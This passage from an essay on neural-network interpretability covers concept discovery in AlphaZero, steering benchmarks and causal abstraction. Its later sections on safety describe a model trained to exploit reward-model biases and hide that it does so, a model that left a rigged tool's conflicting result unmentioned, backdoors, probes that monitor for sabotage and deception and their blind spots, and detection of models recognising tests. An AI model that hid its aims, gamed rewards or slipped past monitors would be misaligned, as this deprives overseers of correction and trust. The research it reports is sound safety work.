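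Buckner connects the problem to a riddle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain time and blue after it. Before that time, every green emerald fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green", but people expect only the second to stay true. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that were useful to their ancestors. This gives people some reason to trust familiar categories, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar ones would predict badly. Buckner suggests that networks may have found some that predict well. "Grue" also shows that an unnatural category may lack only a name. Goodman had to invent the word, but its definition fits on one line and anyone can learn it.

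People can sometimes tell what a network is responding to even when an image looks like nonsense. Buckner reports that in experiments by Zhou and Firestone, people did well above chance at guessing the labels networks had given such images. But those images contained visible patterns, so the result may not extend to changes to an image that are too small to see.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful the invisible features are. They trained networks on images that contained only robust or only non-robust features, using four training methods. One method used labels, and the other three used tasks that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, as a share of the accuracy that the same method achieved with ordinary images.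 For CIFAR-10, the lowest share across the four methods was 79% for robust features and 31% for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts that work for one kind of training. That is a good reason not to treat them as discoveries about the world, but a shortcut that a classifier uses is still part of how it works, so an explanation of the classifier has to account for it.

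In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a rival explanation, that adversarial examples come largely from interference between features that share directions. An invisible change to an image might then work by slightly altering many features at once, each of which could have an ordinary name. In toy networks, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. For a realistic image classifier, they report only that training for robustness affects superposition, which leaves open how much of the classifier's original vulnerability came from interference.

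### New concepts in AlphaZero

Chess is a better domain for testing whether people can learn what a network has learned, because researchers can compare a player's moves with the program's. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in the form of directions in the network's activations. They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve something learned late in training. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with a worse line that it had considered. They then looked for a direction *v* along which the chosen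 line scored at least as high as the worse one at every step:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \;\text{ for all } t \le T$$

*z_t⁺* and *z_t⁻* are the activations after *t* steps of the chosen line and the worse line, and *T* is the length of the line. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v* favours directions with few non-zero entries (an all-zero *v* would satisfy the condition but is useless). The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something, and in both cases no step requires a person to name a concept.

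Many of the resulting directions stood for familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they collected other positions that satisfied its inequalities. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version in less than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

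To test for novelty, they tried to rebuild each remaining direction from the main patterns in the network's activations on human games, and then from those on AlphaZero's own games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the smaller error, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

A concept passes the novelty filter if human games represent it less well than AlphaZero's games do, but people might still be able to describe it. The teachability filter discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn, so the study can show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's new concepts, but not what share of them people can't learn.

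### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles took part in the test. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
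|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Their scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain but present the study as a proof of concept. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

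The new puzzles may also have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues think top players are less prone to the second effect, since they routinely look for moves that aren't obvious, but they can't rule it out. A control group studying unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to settle this. When the researchers made that comparison with student networks, random positions also improved play, though much less than positions chosen for a concept did.

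The researchers found the concepts hard to put into words without oversimplifying them. They roughly describe one as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board. In their example, AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, whereas most players would keep attacking the enemy king with a rook.

Another concept involves exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term gain. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then withdraws it to the square the grandmaster would have chosen in the first place. The advanced pawn leaves the enemy king exposed, which makes it worthwhile to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. In a second puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Each plan is easy enough to explain in a paragraph, but Schut and colleagues admit that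 it isn't clear exactly what the two have in common.

These concepts therefore have no established word, and they may have no short, accurate description. The study doesn't show that a longer description is impossible, and its best evidence suggests that people can learn the concepts. Hewitt and colleagues, who cite the study in arguing for new words, call the concepts alien but learnable. But they expect people to remain unable to reason about adversarial examples.

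### Human concepts in deeper layers

If a chess network develops its own concepts as it processes a position, human concepts might be harder to find in its later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, using an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained simple classifiers on its activations to detect six human concepts, including control of the centre and secure advanced squares for knights. The classifiers were up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but typically 50% to 65% accurate by layer 15.

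Lomasov and colleagues describe the later layers as drifting towards "alien representations". But they measured how six human concepts faded, not what replaced them. The later layers have to produce a move, and may drop information that is no longer needed. The remaining information could be as easy to put into words as "this move is good".

Another of their results is better evidence that concepts people and the network seem to share are in fact different. They trained classifiers on ordinary chess and tested them on a variant in which the pieces start in shuffled positions. For the knight concept, the accuracy of one type of classifier fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. People apply the concept in both games, but what the classifier had found in the network matched it less well in the variant, a difference that using the familiar name would hide.

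Human vocabulary can describe some of what AlphaZero learned. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human concepts can be predicted accurately from its activations, even though it was trained without human games.

### Descriptions of unlimited length

In one sense, people could put any feature into words if the description could be any length, because a network's features are the results of arithmetic and a person can read arithmetic aloud. But reading out the chess transformer's 270 million parameters at one per second would take more than eight years, and it would explain no more than a printout of the weights.

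The reply is more substantial if a description has to say, in terms people already understand, what a feature's instances have in common. Some features may not have such a description. But neither the image experiments nor the chess study establishes that any feature lacks one. It is hard to see how an experiment could, because failing to find a description may only mean that nobody has thought of it yet.

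Hewitt and colleagues grant that any concept may have a description, but this doesn't weaken their case for new words. The point is less useful to someone who thinks an explanation must be in words. A description that takes years to read would meet that requirement, but it wouldn't let anyone predict a new case quickly or spot a mistake, which were the main practical reasons for wanting words.

### Learning from examples

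The grandmasters improved without being given either a phrase or a formula. They studied only a list of positions with AlphaZero's moves, which is closer to an operational account. But they also did better on positions that were not on the list. The direction *v* and its inequalities gave an exact operational account, but the grandmasters never saw it.

If they learned the concepts, they gained a skill. Someone who identifies understanding with ability, as de Regt does, could say that they now understand the concepts to some degree. Someone who agrees with Lipton that an explanation has to be explicit would say that nobody has explained the concepts to them. Learning by example is therefore neither a verbal nor an operational explanation, though it can give people some of what they want from one. It also counts against the idea that people can't grasp what they can't put into words.

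Examples also leave it uncertain what someone has learned. Two grandmasters might study examples of the same concept and improve equally, even though one learned to consider regrouping on the far side of the board and the other learned only to distrust the obvious move. Puzzles in which those two rules lead to different moves would show which rule each player had learned, but such puzzles are much easier to design once the players have said what they are looking for.

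Schut and colleagues write that their puzzles "bypass" the need for a common language between people and AI. That may work for one player studying a set of positions alone. But players who wanted to discuss those positions would probably soon name the pattern, as chess players have named forks and pins. The puzzles would initially define the name, and the players would find out whether they all meant the same thing by it when they argued about new positions.

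## Whether operational tests settle what a feature is

Operational accounts seem to have an advantage because anyone who runs a feature's formula gets the same number, while chess players who disagree about a new term can't settle the matter by calculation. But Bridgman held that a concept is nothing more than a set of measuring operations, and critics objected that every new instrument would then create a new concept. Physicists can treat a length measured with a ruler and one measured with a light signal as the same quantity because the two methods give the same result wherever both apply. Interpretability researchers also have several instruments, but these often give different results.

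### Detecting a concept and producing it

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested how well various methods detect a concept in a model's activations and how well they make the model express it. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, using labels from public sparse autoencoders. In the detection test, a method had to tell passages that express the concept from passages that don't, including some that use a related word in another sense. In the steering test, they altered Gemma's activations while it followed an instruction. Another language model then rated the answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and reading fluently (*f*). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

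$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

The score is 0 if any rating is 0, so a method can't score well by filling the answer with the concept while ruining everything else.

One of the best detectors was a simple direction, the average activation over passages with the concept minus the average over passages without it. The same direction steered poorly. In the larger Gemma model it scored 0.32 at layer 20 and 0.16 at layer 31, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. Sparse autoencoder features did badly at both detection and steering.

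Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attribute part of that failure to the choice of features. Researchers usually choose a feature for steering by looking at the text that activates it. Arad and colleagues instead gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most if it fed straight into the model's output. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures how much a strong intervention on the feature promotes them:

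$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Here *p* is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, *r* is that token's rank among all possible next tokens, and |*V*| is the number of possible tokens. If the intervention makes "hair" the model's top prediction with probability 0.8, and "hair" was very unlikely before, the output score is about 0.8.

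Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. A feature in layer 8 of one Gemma model is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Steering hard with it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers". Features in early layers tended to have high input scores and features in late layers high output scores, while those in the middle scored low on both. Those middle-layer features may affect only later features, which neither score measures.

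Arad and colleagues then repeated the *AxBench* steering test using only features whose output score was at least 0.1. The table gives the results for the larger Gemma model.

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Request in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Difference between averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder features, *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, Arad and colleagues, all | 0.293 | 0.387 |
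| Autoencoder features, Arad and colleagues, filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filtered scores are about three times those in *AxBench*, but filtering can't explain all of the gain, since the same study's unfiltered features also scored higher than those in *AxBench*. Filtering raised the score over those unfiltered features by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out the features that failed, so they probably cover fewer concepts than the other rows.

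*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the overall verdict of *AxBench* and argues that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Even if so, a feature's success at detection may be a poor guide to its effects.

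*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports a similar gap in the small model GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to" with the right name. Some features responded far more strongly to one name than to the others, but the more selective a feature was, the less ablating it tended to matter (a correlation of −0.56). With fifteen of these features ablated at once, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts. When the prompts changed, the features' effects weakened considerably even where their activity did not. This is a small study of one old model, so the correlation may not hold elsewhere, but the ablation shows that very selective features can be dispensable.

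Bridgman's critics were therefore right about a phrase such as "the hair feature", which may refer to whatever detects hair or to whatever makes the model write about it. But different results from two tests don't have to mean that there are two features. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet shows the difference. The magnet reveals another property of the same filing, just as steering can reveal another property of the same direction. An operational account can list both properties, as long as researchers measure each one instead of measuring one and assuming the other.

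### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers have to choose a direction before they can test it, and Leask and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders of different sizes yield different features. For example, a small autoencoder might have one weekday feature where a larger one has a separate feature for each day. At the word "Tuesday", ablating the weekday feature could change the activation in nearly the same way as ablating the Tuesday feature. That experiment would not show which autoencoder, if either, divides the activation as the network does.

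Good scores don't settle what a feature is either. Shi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one of the network's features into several. They also cite a study by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting values throughout training did almost as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

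An operational account can specify exactly what any feature in a given dictionary does, but exact measurements of a feature don't show that the network itself has a corresponding unit.

### Many algorithms in one small network

Researchers who agree on which parts of a network to study may still disagree about what those parts compute. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when two input bits differ. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search it exhaustively.

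They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found 45,543 interpretations consistent with the circuits' activations, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and using interchange interventions to look for each one in the network. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

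One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is the sum of the two input bits, which is 0, 1 or 2. If a researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes OR. If the threshold is 1.5 instead, it computes AND. Both interpretations fit every activation. The formula "the sum of the two bits" is unambiguous, and the researcher has to choose an interpretation only when reducing three values to two. An explanation has to leave out some detail to be shorter than the network, and leaving out different details can produce different explanations.

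Méloux and colleagues found that as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation, and preferring the simplest did not narrow the choice to one.

These numbers probably overstate the difficulty for realistic tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases that could distinguish rival explanations, and training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. Many of the explanations also describe the same algorithm and differ only in where they place it in the network. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

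A circuit that works alone is also weak evidence of how the complete network works, because the network may not rely on it. Nanda and colleagues tested the clock account more strictly by also showing that the network fails without its ten main directions.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable to someone who wants only prediction and control. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Accepting several explanations is harder to justify when one of them claims that the network computes OR *before* anything else, since another that fits equally well may contradict that claim.

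### A translation that contains the algorithm

Causal abstraction requires an algorithm and a network to respond alike to matching interventions. The definition alone does not limit how researchers translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation only has to be reversible, almost any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it.

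A simplified version of their construction uses the task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or both differ. Suppose a network has only memorised the answers, but a researcher claims that it checks each pair separately and then compares the results. In input P, both pairs match, so the answer is yes. In input Q, only the second pair matches, so the answer is no.

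The researcher describes one layer of the network with two new coordinates and writes a unique tag for each input in both. P's activation becomes (1, 1) and Q's becomes (2, 2). The researcher declares that the first coordinate holds the result of the first check. This works because the tag identifies the input. A 1 means P, whose first pair matches, and a 2 means Q, whose first pair differs. The second coordinate holds everything else about the input.

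Now the researcher runs an interchange intervention by swapping the first coordinate between the inputs.

| Coordinates | How they arise | Answer the algorithm requires |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | P, unaltered | Yes |
| (2, 2) | Q, unaltered | No |
| (2, 1) | P with the first coordinate from Q | No |
| (1, 2) | Q with the first coordinate from P | Yes |

No input produces (2, 1) or (1, 2), so the researcher can decide which activations they stand for. She assigns (2, 1) to an unused activation that makes the network answer no, and (1, 2) to one that makes it answer yes. Every swap then gives the answer the algorithm requires. If she does the same for all other inputs, the unchanged memorising network will pass every test, even though the two checks exist only in the translation.

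The proof needs enough unused activations for all the swaps. There are always enough, because even an infinite list couldn't hold every value an activation can take, though it could hold every possible text. The proof also assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, that some activation at each layer leads to each possible answer, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models.

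They also trained such translations, again for the task of working out which of two people receives something. The proposed algorithm first identifies the order of the names. Using a neural network as the translation, they matched this algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so the translation must have supplied the algorithm. In a separate experiment on the task with two pairs, one proposed algorithm matched only about half the time, which they attribute to a translation network that was too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable translation exists, but training may not find it.

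Hilary Putnam and John Searle had raised a similar worry about computers and brains, as Geiger and colleagues explain. They challenged theories on which a physical system carries out a computation whenever some mapping links its states to the computation's states, because such a mapping is too easy to find. David Chalmers and others replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations. The new theorem shows that even this is not enough if researchers can describe the parts however they like.

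### Interventions through an unused pathway

The construction relies on activations that never occur when the network runs normally. Simple interventions can have the same fault. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that swapping values along a direction can change a network's behaviour through a pathway the network doesn't normally use, which Méloux and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

Suppose a network has to report whether a text mentions Tuesday or Friday. Its first neuron is 1 for Tuesday and −1 for Friday, but nothing later reads it. Its second neuron is always 0, although later layers would respond if it changed. The third neuron is also 1 for Tuesday and −1 for Friday, and it normally determines the answer:

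$$\text{score} = \text{third neuron} + 3 \times \text{second neuron}$$

The network answers "Tuesday" if the score is positive and "Friday" if it is negative. An experimenter tests the direction that points equally along the first two neurons, which have the values (−1, 0) for Friday and (1, 0) for Tuesday. The experimenter moves the Friday activation along this direction until its position on the direction matches Tuesday's, which gives (0, 1). The second neuron is now 1, so the score is −1 + 3 = 2, and the network answers "Tuesday". The opposite swap makes it answer "Friday". The direction therefore passes the interchange test perfectly, even though in the unaltered network the first neuron has no effect on the answer and the second never changes.

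Zhengxuan Wu, who also worked on *AxBench*, and several colleagues replied to Makelov. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu's group argued that such illusions may be products of particular evaluations and depend on how one defines causality. Méloux and colleagues report that the group also argued that the explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the network. In the example, the direction can indeed be used to change the answer reliably, but that doesn't show where the network normally gets the answer from.

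### Limiting translations and predicting new cases

One remedy is to allow only certain translations, such as rotations of the activation space. Sutter and colleagues found in their experiments that rotations came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model that could do the task, but they admit they have no formal reason to prefer rotations. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store information in patterns a rotation can't separate, though they know of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained language model. Rotations also don't prevent the problem with the unused pathway, since the misleading direction in that example comes from rotating the axes of two neurons.

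A better check is to predict cases that played no part in finding the explanation. Sutter and colleagues' translation failed on names that had not appeared in its training. In the Tuesday example, a new kind of intervention reveals the problem. If the network got the day from the misleading direction, removing that direction would leave it unable to tell the days apart. Instead, the removal turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) and makes the score −0.5 for Tuesday and 0.5 for Friday. The network still tells the days apart but gets both wrong, which the explanation does not predict.

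Geiger and colleagues accept that a network counts as carrying out an algorithm even under a strange translation, because the translation provides some control over the network. But they don't think every such claim explains much. If a child really solves the task by comparing two pairs of objects, the child should also cope with pairs of arrows pointing up or down, provided they can tell up from down. Geiger and colleagues cite a later study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with rotations helped predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

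### Matching the claim to the test

Some disputes about a feature arise when people draw a strong conclusion from a test that supports only a weak one. Shi and colleagues describe six levels of claim that help distinguish stronger conclusions from weaker ones. The table adds, for each level, an example of supporting evidence and a way the feature could still mislead.

| Claim | Example of evidence | What may still be wrong |
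|---|---|---|
| The activation carries information about the feature | A decoder predicts it better than a guess that ignores the activation | The network may not use the information |
| A stated kind of decoder reads it accurately | Accurate detection in new passages | Steering may have no useful effect |
| Its direction is known | Different training runs recover the same direction | The direction may play no part in the behaviour |
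| The rebuilt activation can replace the original | Behaviour stays the same after replacement | Other features may rebuild it equally well |
| Changing it alters behaviour through the claimed pathway | Steering, plus a check of the pathway | The account may fail for other interventions |
| The account predicts interventions not used to build it | Successful predictions about new changes | Later cases may still contradict it |

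A claim at one level doesn't necessarily imply the claims at all the earlier levels. For example, an autoencoder can rebuild an activation well enough to preserve the network's behaviour without having found the network's own directions. Steering alone isn't enough to establish a claim at the fifth level, because it doesn't show which pathway carried the effect.

### Whether words avoid these problems

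Verbal descriptions confuse detection with steering too, and may hide the confusion. From the label "hair", a reader can't tell whether a feature responds to hair or makes the model mention it. A longer description could make this clear, but only after somebody has run both tests. Verbal descriptions also depend on the choice of dictionary, and high scores don't show that the choice was right. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which automated descriptions scored highly even on random structure.

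A verbal description can fit all the conflicting algorithms if it claims less. "This network computes whether two bits differ" is true under all 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network, but it describes the whole network and doesn't explain any neuron. Anyone who adds that a particular neuron computes whether at least one bit is 1 has chosen one of the competing interpretations.

Words don't prevent arbitrary translations either. Anyone can understand "whether the first pair matches", but a researcher free to choose any translation could attach that phrase to a memorising network. Familiar words help only if people agree beforehand what counts as an instance and don't adjust the translation to make the phrase fit. "Active on the names of days" meets this condition fairly well, because people already know which words name days and can check them against the feature's measured activations.

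A phrase that describes only what activates a feature also leaves out pathways, so a misleading intervention can't undermine it. In the Tuesday example, "positive for Tuesday and negative for Friday" correctly describes the first neuron. But a reader who took it to explain the network's answer would be wrong, because the answer doesn't depend on that neuron. Changing only that neuron would show this, since the answer would stay the same.

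## Which safety tasks need words and which do not

A phrase that correctly tells a reader which day a neuron indicates can still mislead someone who wants to change the network's answer. One response is that the usefulness of any explanation depends on its purpose, so whether a feature needs a verbal description does too. Safety work is a good test of this view because people who do it want explanations for very different reasons. They may be tracing a fault, watching for a known danger, trying to guarantee that a disaster won't happen, or answering to someone a system has harmed.

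### Finding a fault that nobody has specified

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to investigate why. An NLA describes activations in English but often gets details wrong. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

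The researchers then counted how often the NLA's text named each language in five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. The text repeatedly named the language of the eventual reply well before the model wrote anything in it, and hardly ever named other foreign languages. This suggested that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language, which would have taught the model to guess each user's "real" language from slight cues. The researchers later found training examples of this kind.

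A classifier could have tested whether the model represented the user as Russian, but only after somebody had thought of the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence than a yes from a model asked directly about the activations, since the yes could be a guess. But the NLA's text only supplied a hypothesis, which the training examples confirmed. The NLA also may not have been necessary, because someone might have found the examples by searching for answers in a different language from their prompts.

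In another investigation, the same researchers checked the NLA's text with an operational method. They gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. The researchers then built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's result. The text quickly gave the researchers a hypothesis, and the graph provided evidence about the cause.

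### Auditing a model with a hidden aim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a problem with a known answer. Earlier researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit its reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on made-up documents about a fictitious Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

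An AI agent had to find out what was wrong with this model. It could always talk to the model, and in some runs it could also use an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, or search the training data. The agent succeeded only if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models, so noticing a habit such as the chocolate was not enough.

Anthropic's announcement of the method reports that agents with NLAs succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test. They revealed features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of a reward-model bias.

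Part of the NLA's advantage may have come from prior knowledge of the fictitious paper, not from the flexibility of English. The researchers trained both tools on ordinary text that did not include the paper, but the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, which had already learned about it. In an earlier study, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the made-up documents and failed with one trained on text without them.

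The NLA's advantage also depended on the set-up. Explanations from NLAs for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. When agents could search the documents from the model's initial training, they often found the Oxford paper almost immediately, and an NLA gave them no further benefit. Even in the conditions where NLAs had the clearest advantage, at least 85% of audits failed.

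An auditor can use a lead from an NLA even if it isn't a faithful description of the activation. The NLA's description of the hidden aim may have come from prior information about the model's training rather than from the activation. The auditor would still have had a true and surprising claim to investigate, which is what an audit needs. But the same text would be a poor explanation of what the activation represented.

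An auditor who uses only verbal descriptions may also miss some faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a planted behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. A model may be unable to put the trigger into words even though other interpretability techniques can detect it.

### Watching for a known property

Once people know what they are looking for, they often don't need a description of the features involved. They can train a linear probe, a classifier that computes a probability from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation:

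$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *h* is the activation, and *w* and *b* are the probe's weights and offset. People collect examples with and without the property, and training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probability *p* is high for the first group and low for the second. Suppose a probe for sabotage has weights (2, −1) and an offset of −3. For the activation (3, 1), the sum is 6 − 1 − 3 = 2, so the probability is 0.88. For (1, 2), the sum is −3 and the probability is 0.05. The weights may combine many features, and people can use the probe without identifying them.

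According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to find out what information a network's activations contained, and later used them as safety monitors. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes matched or beat small language models that did the same job by reading the text, and used orders of magnitude less computation. A probe can also screen every conversation and pass the ones it flags to a language model. This combination worked better than either alone, except when the language model was the largest one tested.

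*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes that detect sabotage and deception without needing access to the model's written reasoning. They outperformed every text monitor that saw only the model's actions, at a fraction of the cost. But false alarms may be a problem in real use. A probe for deception is also limited by the accuracy of the model's beliefs. If a model repeats a falsehood that it represents as true, its activations may contain no sign of the error.

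For this task, producing words adds computation but little benefit. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to run one on every token of a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens. A probe does a single short calculation per activation.

People still chose and named the property and decided which examples counted as sabotage, so the probe depends on a verbal category even though its features have no verbal description. The lack of a description matters more when the probe raises a false alarm, because its weights don't show whether it responded to sabotage or to something that accompanied it in the training examples. Engineers can measure how often false alarms happen without knowing why, but to correct them they will probably want to know what the false alarms have in common.

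Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an NLA to watch for a known property, whether Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test even when it didn't say so. They took 50 random tokens from each response, and a language model checked whether the NLA's text for any of them referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports that this flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but less than 1% of real conversations. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards recognising tests, and it fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic. They conclude that the measure is useful for comparing situations but not for telling how strongly the model suspects a test. They also accept that a linear probe might work instead.

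### Proofs that measure understanding

A monitor warns when something looks wrong, but it can't guarantee how a model will behave on untested inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an account of how a network works to prove such guarantees. They trained 151 very small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

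A proof here is a calculation from the weights that yields a figure *b*, together with an argument that the network's average accuracy can't be lower:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{accuracy}\right] \ge b$$

The most direct proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs (about 17 million). It gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. A shorter proof uses the fact that the output is a weighted mixture of contributions from the four input numbers. If the network is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. Even shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

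Gross and colleagues counted the quantities that someone would still have to fill in by observation, as a measure of how much each proof leaves unexplained. The table gives rounded figures.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Use the mixture | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

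Shorter proofs left less unexplained but guaranteed a lower accuracy. Length alone can't measure understanding, since a proof that accuracy is at least 0% is very short and takes no insight. A good account of a network has to make the proof short while keeping the guarantee close to the true accuracy. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the account more closely.

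*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for grading any account of a network's causal mechanism on both accuracy and simplicity. The grade doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the wording. But people devised these proofs after they had worked out the mechanism by ordinary methods and could state it in a sentence. The proofs can test an account, but they don't show that researchers can find one without verbal understanding.

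The method has only worked on one-layer networks with a toy task. The main obstacle is that a proof must assume the worst about everything the account leaves out. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the network separately, the errors were small, but they could not rule out the errors adding up in the most harmful way. Their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up.

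### Explanations that no person has to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, wants formal explanations of how networks behave. It funded the work on compact proofs, but its paper *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that proofs will not scale to large networks because they must allow for every accidental interaction. ARC prefers heuristic explanations, which assume there is no hidden structure unless somebody has pointed it out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but anyone who treats the digits as random will expect this. Unlike a proof, this estimate can be revised if someone finds a pattern.

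ARC measures the quality of such an explanation in bits of surprise:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains}$$

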